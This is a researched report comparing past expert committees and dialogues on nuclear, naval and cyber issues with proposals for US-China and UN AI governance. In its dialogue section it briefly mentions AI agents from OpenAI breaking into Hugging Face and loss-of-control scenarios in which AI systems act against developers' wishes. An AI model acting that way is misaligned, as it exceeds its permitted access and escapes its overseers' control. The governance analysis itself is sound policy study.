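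President Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, a financier. Baruch kept much of the plan but added punishments that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. Five days after he presented the plan in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position in the next six months. On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

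Neither country slowed its bomb programme during the talks. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The number of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough, so it can't be blamed solely on Baruch's changes to the report. They also think the veto mattered little in practice, since the only real sanction against a violator would have been a threat of war. The Department of Energy describes a private exchange in which a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The United States would not give up the bomb while Soviet troops threatened Europe, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

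The consultants believed that others who studied the facts as closely would reach similar conclusions, but nobody tested this on the Soviets, whose agreement mattered. Soviet scientists took no part in the study, and the published report omitted some facts for security reasons. The committee changed American policy for a few months but had no means of persuading Soviet leaders.

### Detecting nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

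At the Geneva Conference of Experts, held from 1 July to 21 August 1958, experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met Soviet, Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegations to study only how nuclear tests could be detected. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests when it announced in March that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower suggested that experts first study whether a country could cheat without being caught. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter but then agreed. The experts' mandate gave them no say on whether testing should stop.

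In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an American account that the CIA later declassified, Scoville reports that evidence changed the Soviet delegation's position more than once. The Soviets had calculated from theory how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the distances were much shorter, and the Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. They also agreed to flights to collect radioactive dust, despite fearing spying. Each state's own planes would make the flights over its territory, with foreign observers on board.

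Underground tests were much harder to identify because they shake the ground as earthquakes do. The experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station is upward, while an earthquake makes the first movement downward at some stations. Five stations had to record this first movement clearly. The Americans wanted about 650 stations, to identify 90% of explosions of one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT). The Soviets offered 100 to 110. The British proposed 160 to 170, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, and the conference recommended this system.

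Between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year would still need on-site inspection. The West wanted these inspections to be automatic and the Soviets wanted a veto over them, so the experts left the question open.

Eisenhower responded one day later. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he welcomed the finding that supervision was technically possible, stressed that Soviet experts shared it, proposed negotiations, and offered to suspend American tests for a year. After a final series of tests that autumn, the three nuclear powers stopped testing until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

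The technical agreement did not last as long. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the Hardtack II tests, held in Nevada the previous October, had made detection look much harder. The experts in Geneva had worked from a single contained underground explosion, Rainier. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts there, told senior US officials that the new data were considerably more reliable. The new data implied that the Geneva system could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. The Soviets refused to consider the data because the Americans had not used the instruments the conference had specified.

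*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) shows that the new American estimates were less accurate than the old ones. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, the number was known to be about zero.

One reason was the conversion from earthquake magnitude, m, to explosive yield, Y, in kilotons. Romney apparently used m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, which makes a magnitude of 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put a typical explosion of that magnitude at the Nevada test site at about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet site the relation was m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so the same magnitude meant only 2.5 kilotons. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, believing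 this would cover only fairly large explosions. Such a ban would have restricted the later Soviet site much more tightly than the American one.

American scientists also worked out that a bomb set off in a large cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. A presidential panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. When the two sides' experts met again in late 1959, they could not write a joint conclusion and attached separate American, British and Soviet statements to their report.

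From then on the governments bargained over the number of inspections. In 1961 the United States asked for 20 a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev would accept two or three. Officials within the Kennedy administration also disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Better seismology could reduce the number of suspicious events, but a president still had to decide how much risk of cheating to accept.

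In July 1963, negotiators left underground tests out of the nuclear test ban. This removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Within two weeks they had a text that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It included no international monitoring because each side trusted its own instruments to detect such tests.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty moved American, Soviet and British nuclear testing underground, which reduced fallout. It hardly slowed weapons development, since the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. President Kennedy had also hoped that a test ban would help limit the spread of nuclear arms, but France and China did not sign, as the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

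This case partly supports Haas's theory of expert influence. Eisenhower acted at once on a joint finding, and the experts' agreement that each side could detect tests in the air and the sea held up. But other factors also favored limits on testing: fear of fallout had been growing since 1954, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and American planners were losing interest in the very large bombs that needed atmospheric tests. Where the experts' work conflicted with what governments wanted, it settled little. Its longest-lasting effect may have been on science. The dispute led Washington to pay for a worldwide network of about 125 seismic stations, and by the late 1960s monitoring was good enough to meet the standard the United States had set in 1963 for a complete ban.

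### Lists for nuclear exporters

Under Article III.2 of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members may supply certain nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if the material involved is under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Safeguards are inspections and related checks that nobody diverts the material to bombs. The treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use but does not list it, so an exporter that applied the phrase to a wide range of equipment could lose orders to a less strict competitor.

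Fifteen supplier states, some of which had not yet joined the treaty, met informally in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 to fill the gap. A Swiss official, Claude Zangger, chaired the meetings. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, the states had to define the equipment and agree on export conditions that would keep commercial competition fair. The Soviet Union did not take part at first. In February and March 1973, its diplomats discussed the committee's draft list with the Americans, proposed additions and said they did not plan to attend the next meeting, according to Nonpro Archive's *Implementation of Article III of the non-proliferation treaty 1973* (2023). These talks allowed Moscow to influence the list before it was ready to join the meetings.

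In September 1974 the committee published its "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same conditions if it resold them. NTI's *Zangger Committee* explains that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Each member adopted them by its own declaration and applied them through its own export licences.

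India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using technology supplied for peaceful use. This alarmed the supplier countries, one of which, France, had refused to join the NPT. A wider group of suppliers, including France, began to meet in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It adopted the Zangger list and added conditions such as physical protection and restraint in selling the technology for making bomb material. The documents in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) suggest that France's participation made the group possible but also limited its guidelines to what the least willing member would accept.

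A trigger list changes behaviour when a licensing officer in a member state refuses an export or attaches conditions to it. The suppliers' guidelines are also not binding, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a government that refuses a sale tells the others so that they can refuse it too. This "no undercut" policy protects an exporter from the main drawback of restraint, which is losing business to a less careful supplier. In the two-state game, it raises the payoff for withholding.

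Determined buyers found gaps in the list. In the late 1970s Pakistan's agents ordered parts for uranium centrifuges from European companies, including electrical inverters that the control lists did not yet cover. The London group then held no full meeting for more than a decade. Members' licensing laws stayed in force, but nobody kept the common list up to date. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had equipped a secret weapons programme largely with dual-use goods, which have civilian as well as nuclear uses. The suppliers met again, agreed on a dual-use list in 1992, and made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities their normal condition of sale.

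Political interests could also override the rules. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the full safeguards condition, although India had never joined the NPT.

The Zangger Committee now has 39 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48. No one can say how many states would have nuclear weapons without their export control lists. Nine have them today, fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. American pressure and security guarantees help to explain why South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes, and other states never wanted the bomb. The lists probably made programmes slower, more expensive and easier to notice. That is still more than most committees achieve, and it depended on a small number of suppliers, an existing legal duty, and goods that customs officers could inspect.

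### Warships at close quarters

American and Soviet warships often harassed one another in the 1960s. They cut across each other's paths and aimed guns and searchlights at each other's bridges, while aircraft flew low over ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. Naval officers and diplomats from both countries negotiated in 1971 and 1972, and their navy chiefs signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

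The agreement required captains to stay well clear of the other side, not to simulate attacks, to signal their intentions and to give notice of dangerous exercises. It did not limit the size of either navy or where ships could sail. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans persuaded them to let captains judge the distance. Each side sent complaints through the naval attachés at the embassies, and delegations of naval officers from both sides met annually to review the year's incidents.

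The officers kept these meetings out of the news and continued them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. They postponed the 1985 session after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. John Lehman, then US secretary of the navy, said that year that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave much of the credit to the meetings' low profile and the two navies' common professional interests. Some of the decline may have come from the general improvement in relations in the early 1970s, but the agreement kept working after that improvement ended.

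It did not settle disputes about the law. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The cause was a disagreement between the two governments about the right of passage, not a misunderstanding between the captains, and the governments settled it in a separate statement in 1989.

China and the United States signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up annual meetings and working groups on safety at sea and in the air but, unlike the 1972 agreement, contained no rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September, months after diplomats had ended the crisis. The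 governments added voluntary rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015.

Beijing has repeatedly suspended the talks to express displeasure. It broke off military contacts in January 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the maritime meetings resumed that October. It cancelled the meetings again in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

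In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous ten years combined. The Pentagon itself judged which intercepts were risky. The increase began almost a year before the talks were suspended in 2022, so the suspension did not start it, although Keohane's theory would predict a link between the two.

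The difference between the two agreements has more to do with the countries' interests than with drafting. The Soviet Union had a navy that sailed the world and benefited from freedom of navigation, and neither it nor the United States wanted an accident, so captains mainly needed to know what the other side would do. China objects to American surveillance near its coast and may regard a dangerous intercept as a way to discourage it, so a consultation about safety gives China little reason to stop.

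### The UN's cyber norms

The UN General Assembly has repeatedly asked small groups of governmental experts to study threats from states' use of information technology and recommend how to respond. The UN chose the members by region, and the five permanent members of the Security Council always had seats. The experts spoke for their governments and could report only by consensus. The first group ended without a report in 2005, and the second produced a short one in 2010.

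In 2013 a UN group of government experts from 15 countries agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 a group from 20 countries added 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyberattacks, damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the 2015 report.

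The next group, of 25 experts, failed in June 2017 because its members could not agree on how international law applies, especially the right of self-defence and the law of armed conflict. Cuba's expert said publicly that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war, and the American expert accused some participants of backing away from what earlier groups had accepted. The same disagreement existed in 2013, but the experts could agree then that the law applied because they did not have to explain what that meant.

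States had meanwhile continued to attack one another. In December 2015, the month in which the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. Within days of the 2017 failure, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. Both governments also blamed NotPetya on Russia, which had a member on all the expert groups.

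The norms have had some effect on how governments speak. Western states cite them when they accuse others of attacks, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted the 11 norms in principle in 2018. If Risse is right that insincere talk can trap a government, the effect should have been larger. But governments can usually deny responsibility for a cyberattack, so they seldom have to justify their conduct under the norms.

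The evidence of restraint is better where talks were backed by a threat. In September 2015, while Washington was considering sanctions, China and the United States agreed not to hack companies to steal their secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had started in mid-2014, before the agreement, and FireEye pointed to American indictments and Chinese military reforms as possible reasons.

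The talks continued after the failure. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival groups, an expert group favoured by Washington and a working group proposed by Moscow and open to all members. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the norms. In 2024 the UN opened a directory of contact points that governments can use during a cyber incident, and in 2025 members agreed to make the talks permanent. The talks have lasted and produced agreements on paper, but the attacks have continued.

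### The cases compared

| Case | Output | Outcome | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan | A detailed plan and a UN vote | The United States adopted a changed version as its proposal; no state gave up anything | None visible |
| Conference of Experts and partial test ban | An agreed detection system; a treaty five years later | A testing pause from 1958 to 1961; three powers ended tests above ground | Less fallout, but weapons development continued |
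| Zangger Committee and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Common lists and conditions of supply | Members applied them through export licences | Probably slower and costlier bomb programmes; some buyers got through |
| US-Soviet naval agreement | Rules for captains and annual reviews | Less harassment at sea | Probably a lower risk of an accidental clash |
| US-China maritime agreement | Meetings; rules only from 2014 | Meetings often suspended; risky encounters continued | No clear reduction |
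| UN cyber groups | Agreed principles and 11 norms | Governments cite the norms, but attacks continued | No clear reduction |

The two strongest results came where the participants already wanted much the same thing and mainly lacked a common rule. Exporters wanted to avoid losing sales through restraint, and admirals wanted to avoid collisions. Both also had people who could put an agreed rule into daily practice, licensing officers in one case and ships' captains in the other. The quality of the documents does not explain the differences in results, since the 1946 report was the most thorough and the 1972 naval agreement was short and plain.

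A realist would point out that these were the easy cases, because the states involved had common interests. Those interests made a solution possible but did not produce one by themselves. The harassment at sea went on for years before the agreement, and the treaty had left the exporters' problem open.

The six cases in the table were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Historians write about major failures and lasting agreements, and pay less attention to the many committees whose reports went unread. It is also hard to tell how each body affected beliefs, because much of the Soviet and Chinese record is unavailable.

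### Does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

Three of the five cases concern nuclear weapons, and proposals for governing AI often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. The usual objection is that AI lacks the features of nuclear technology that made nuclear controls workable.

Governments owned and paid for the early nuclear programmes, so their delegations could promise restraint on behalf of the people who would have to practise it. Companies build most advanced AI, so a government that makes a promise abroad must then persuade or compel them to keep it. A model's weights can also be copied at almost no cost, whereas producing more enriched uranium takes a large plant. No instrument can count those copies, but inspectors can weigh uranium and seismometers can record nuclear tests.

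The incentives also differ. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage to a state that can already retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A government that expects continuing gains has more to lose by pausing. In 1946 everyone knew what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, but AI has caused no comparable disaster, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is.

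Defenders of the analogy answer that chips resemble nuclear material much more than software does, because they are physical objects and few companies make them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite the nuclear and chemical regimes as models for tracking chips and licensing large training runs. Baker, whose work is included in Hatz's review, argues that governments could make an AI treaty no harder to verify than what they have managed before if they focused on hardware and prepared the methods in time.

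A supplier group for chips could copy the Zangger method quite closely, with a common list, national licences and a promise not to take sales that another member has refused. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them. And a country that obtains a finished model does not need the chips that trained it, whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium. Hatz notes that even leading advocates of chip controls recognise that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

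The speed of AI progress is a further difficulty. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a limit of 10²⁵ computing operations for a training run and accept that better methods will make any fixed limit obsolete, so an expert panel would have to revise it regularly. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, it would fall to about a twenty-third in three years, roughly the time the Zangger Committee took to agree on its first list. A limit that was right at the start would then let through models far more capable than the ones it was meant to stop. Because the physics of making bomb material hardly changed, the suppliers' group could survive a decade without revising its list, though the delay did some harm.

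Hatz defends the analogy on broader grounds, arguing that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ because it supplies concepts, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The warnings about what is unlikely to work are the most valuable of these. For example, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan of 1946 that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one state's lead. The point about ambition deserves less weight because, although the plan shows that a government will seriously consider giving up a monopoly on a dangerous technology, no government did so at the time.

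Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear years as a single case that one large historical accident might have changed. They therefore focus less on how the episode ended than on how officials handled information and formed beliefs. On that reading, the 1958 conference may be more useful for understanding AI than the Baruch Plan. Its experts had to design a monitoring system using data from one underground explosion, and each new set of data shifted the political argument. Tests of AI models are also at an early stage, and a committee that turns early results into a fixed threshold could make the same kind of mistake, setting it too high or too low.

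The objections about uranium and copying also do not apply to the other two cases. Captains could keep their distance without anyone counting warships, and after an AI accident, as after a near-collision at sea, rivals who both want to avoid a fight may need to explain quickly what happened. For published model weights, the nearest precedent is the UN's work on cyber security, where private companies own much of the technology, tools spread by copying, and attackers are hard to identify. States agreed on more norms there than in the other cases, but changed their conduct less.

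## Which committees and dialogues have been recommended for AI?

Most of the bodies that researchers and officials have recommended for AI resemble something states have tried before, such as a committee of scientists, a naval consultation or a hotline. Some would establish facts, while others would pass on warnings, act jointly against criminals and terrorists, or prepare rules, but hardly any could overrule a government.

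### Establishing the facts

The International Security Advisory Board is a group of outside experts who advise the US State Department on arms control. In October 2023 it completed a report on what AI would mean for arms control, nonproliferation and verification. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the board expected AI tools to help the United States detect hostile nuclear weapons programmes early. It also warned that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development". By this account, the board worried mainly about the spread of weapons rather than of AI itself. The spread of AI adds to that danger when a model that can help make such weapons becomes free to download.

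The board could only advise the government that appointed it, and Beijing has no reason to accept its findings.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body recommended an independent scientific panel and a policy dialogue (Camelli and de Mooij, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The panel would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, and governments would discuss policy twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. The advisory body also considered an international agency with monitoring and enforcement powers but did not recommend one for the time being. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, but the dialogue meets only once a year.

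Neither body would block any of the routes by which AI spreads between states. A UN panel could measure how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models. For now, mostly British and American institutions do this, and governments that distrust them might accept a UN panel's figures more readily.

An annual report is slow, so *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that the panel also support an early-warning system. The system would identify and classify risks from frontier models, and each risk's classification would determine who discusses it. Experts and technical staff would handle manageable risks, joined by professional organisations when a risk concerned their field. National representatives, and if necessary senior leaders, would discuss risks that might affect whole systems. The people who classify risks would therefore have real influence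 over ministers' agendas, and a government would have a reason to dispute a classification if one of its own companies had built the model.

### Warnings and crisis talks

During an incident, states need to communicate faster and more privately than a UN panel allows. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed copying two Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow. The first set up a hotline in 1963, and the second, from 1971, stressed the need to report nuclear accidents over that line and also covered warnings of planned missile launches. The AI version would cover civilian and military systems, and each side might also announce its major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. For example, if an American drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, the US military could tell the Chinese that the drone's actions were unintended.

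Washington and Beijing have had a hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. Ruhl cites reports that the top American general used the defence link in 2020 to reassure Chinese officers who feared a surprise attack. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, focus more on the failures. Calls on the hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the Hainan collision of 2001. A call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice, and the person who answers may not understand an AI incident.

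Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote their plan after the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026. They define an AI incident as a single event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. The definition would cover a case in which non-state actors stole a frontier model's weights and copies spread out of control. The two states would use different channels for an attack that one could clearly attribute to the other. The State Department might run the American end of the line with help from CAISI, and the foreign ministry might run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts.

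Participation would be voluntary, and governments would use the channel to share technical facts, but not to share intelligence or discuss who was to blame. These limits make the channel easier to accept, but they also exclude what a suspicious government would most want to know, which is whether a supposed accident was really an attack. Because each government could choose what to report, the other could infer very little from its silence.

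A later proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would make incident notification part of a standing dialogue (AIRID) with four functions. Officials would agree on definitions and a classification of AI risks and incidents, since a duty to report an "incident" means little until both sides define the word the same way. They would also routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and their domestic rules, establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and consult after an incident and review what had happened.

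AIRID would help with model theft after the fact, by limiting the damage. If a criminal group stole an American model and ran it on rented computers in Asia, shared definitions would let officials know whether the theft counted as an incident. They would also know whom to call under the notification procedure, and a later review might show how the thieves got in. None of this would recover the weights, but Chinese authorities could warn their banks and cloud companies.

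A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups and introduce the arrangement in phases. Appointed representatives would lead it, as they led the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, yearly US-China talks that ended in 2016. The subgroups would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, from military and civilian fields. Existing defence channels would handle questions about military AI in the physical world, such as armed drones.

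Godek and Elmgren take the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. They conclude from past dialogues that the United States and China can keep talking if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The maritime talks have survived, but with long gaps, including one from late 2021 to April 2024, according to AFP's *US, China resume talks on safe military interactions* (2024).

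The precedent is evidence that a dialogue can last, but weaker evidence that it can do much good. Doshi (2020), then a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, judged the maritime agreement less binding, detailed and effective than the US-Soviet naval agreement it imitated. He wrote that, after three decades of effort, mechanisms between Washington and Beijing "provide little utility". The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists seven such mechanisms, from the maritime agreement to a 2019 crisis communication group. The governments later disbanded one of the seven.

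AIRID would also share the maritime agreement's original weakness, because its four functions set out when officials should talk but not how developers should behave. The National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, had suggested something closer to the US-Soviet agreement, for autonomous systems. AIRID's participants would also differ from those in the maritime talks. According to the South China Morning Post, the American delegation to a maritime round in Qingdao included officials from the Pacific Fleet and Pacific Air Forces. Those commands can give orders to the crews who meet Chinese ships and aircraft. The State Department cannot give orders to AI companies' engineers in the same way, which is a good reason for Godek and Elmgren to include industry.

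It is also unclear which officials should attend. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American bodies with some part in governing frontier AI, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CAISI. None is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with foreign governments about risk. China divides authority among at least as many bodies. A hotline would help only if the office that answered it could get the others to act.

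### A dialogue about slowing down

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) sets out a more ambitious agenda for the same two governments. The Washington think tank wrote it for talks planned for September 2026. Its main concern is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people cannot stop them. "Pacing the frontier" means deliberately moderating the speed of the most advanced development. The think tank proposed five deliverables:

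- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a regular working group, with a date for its next meeting before the end of the year;
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish their latest research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on keeping AI under control;
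- a joint statement by Presidents Trump and Xi on the risk and on further talks.

The Center for American Progress recommends beginning with a narrow definition and opening the talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The definition would answer a concern of China's state broadcaster, which had asked the United States in a post to separate real security threats from technological competition. The Center treats that request as a usable starting point. The briefing might lower the benefit that Beijing expects from racing ahead, as a committee's finding does in the two-state game.

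The working group would bring together officials, scientists, companies and independent AI safety groups, but would have no power to order a slowdown. Each side would describe how it uses tests and restrictions to control the pace, and the group would explore a Chinese suggestion to test jointly for seriously harmful capabilities.

The argument for sharing safety research is that a safety technique does not give its owner a lasting advantage, while keeping it secret makes it more likely that someone else will build a model nobody can control. The Center for American Progress thinks publishing could be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate, since Chinese developers might build American safety methods into models that people download worldwide. The proposal would deliberately spread more AI knowledge through published research. But safety methods can also make a model more useful. Training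 on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make systems follow people's wishes, helped turn language models into successful products.

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the administration had chosen to lead the American delegation, rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". If that was his real reason, the obstacle was his belief that China was unlikely to hold back, which dialogue could change. The Center for American Progress concedes that Chinese cooperation might not alter the American position. In that case, the payoff from going ahead alone is too high for reassurance to help.

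### Joint action against non-state groups

Governments might find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than to restrain each other. American and Chinese members of a Track 2 dialogue explore this idea in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of four essays. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run the dialogue since October 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the dialogue has lasted because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that its role is to test ideas before governments have settled their positions.

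Kyle Chan opens the collection with three proposals. The United States and China would agree on safety guidelines for deploying models, including limits on help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, so that attackers could not switch to models from the country with laxer rules. Government agencies and industry groups would share information about people who had tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and the models' answers. Emergency lines would help the two governments find out who was behind an attack, for instance if a terrorist group made its attack look like the other state's work.

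The guidelines would work best for models that people can use only through a company's service. Users can remove refusals from a model whose weights are published, so a common standard for refusals would also need a common policy on publishing weights. Sharing examples of misuse is also risky, because a prompt that defeated one company's safeguards may defeat another's. Chan wants the emergency line to clarify the source of an attack, while Elmgren and Koh would exclude attribution from theirs. Chan's version would be more valuable in a crisis but harder to agree on, because identifying an attacker may require a government to reveal how it monitors foreign networks.

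The Chinese contributors support cooperation but attach conditions. Qi Haotian wants it to focus on specific dangers, proceed in small steps and leave room for economic development. It could start with parallel safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, along with technical exchanges and joint exercises in Track 2 meetings. He opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities because he thinks such limits could widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries.

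Zheng Lefeng's proposal is closer to a non-proliferation policy, but it applies to non-state groups. He would restrict their access to the most dangerous capabilities and to the inputs needed to build them, without trying to hold back American or Chinese AI development. He doubts that action by these two states would be enough, because attackers will look for the least regulated systems anywhere. He therefore recommends that Washington and Beijing revive their official dialogue, agree on "red lines", promote them in regional and global forums, and use the UN to clarify what each state must do to prevent misuse.

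Michael O'Hanlon, the other American contributor, endorses Chan's recommendations but questions whether they will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that helped inspectors check earlier arms agreements. He expects such measures to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using advanced technologies against one another, which he thinks will require China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist.

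A common enemy makes mutual restraint more attractive, but keeping dangerous models from criminals would burden China and the United States unequally. Chinese companies build most of the popular open-weight models, so a rule against publishing the most dangerous ones would probably hurt China more, at least at first. The Chinese government could reasonably suspect that a policy aimed at terrorists would also help American companies.

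### Steps towards rules

Some proposals treat dialogue as preparation for binding commitments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to keep states from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) too soon. Its proposed measures include secure lines between American and Chinese officials, yearly confidential disclosures about high-consequence systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The disclosures would leave out weights and algorithms so that they would not give a rival the means to copy a system.

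*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty that could grow in stages. States would first agree on objectives, principles and a procedure, and set up a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all members. They would then negotiate separate agreements, called protocols, on particular subjects. A disagreement about sharing AI's economic benefits, for example, would not have to delay a protocol on catastrophic risks.

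A protocol on public safety would come early. It could create a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint research laboratory and a way to settle disputes. Members would promise not to allow unacceptably dangerous AI within their territory and to cooperate with verification. The rules would depend on how dangerous a system was:

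| Risk to the world's safety | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | A licence under common standards, possibly with outside testing and protection of the weights |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in an international joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until better safeguards exist |

This scheme would restrict spread more directly than any of the dialogues. Its requirement that licensed developers protect weights from leaks would in practice rule out open-weight release. The joint laboratory resembles the Atomic Development Authority of the 1946 plan, and the leading state would again have to decide whether to give up its lead.

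This approach depends on sorting systems into the right category. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000 a year, and suggest that governments could debate AI risks in similar terms. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model with much confidence, and the seismologists of 1958 showed how easily early technical estimates can go wrong. The process can also be slow. The UN climate convention, one of the paper's examples of the form, dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions cuts took effect only in 2005.

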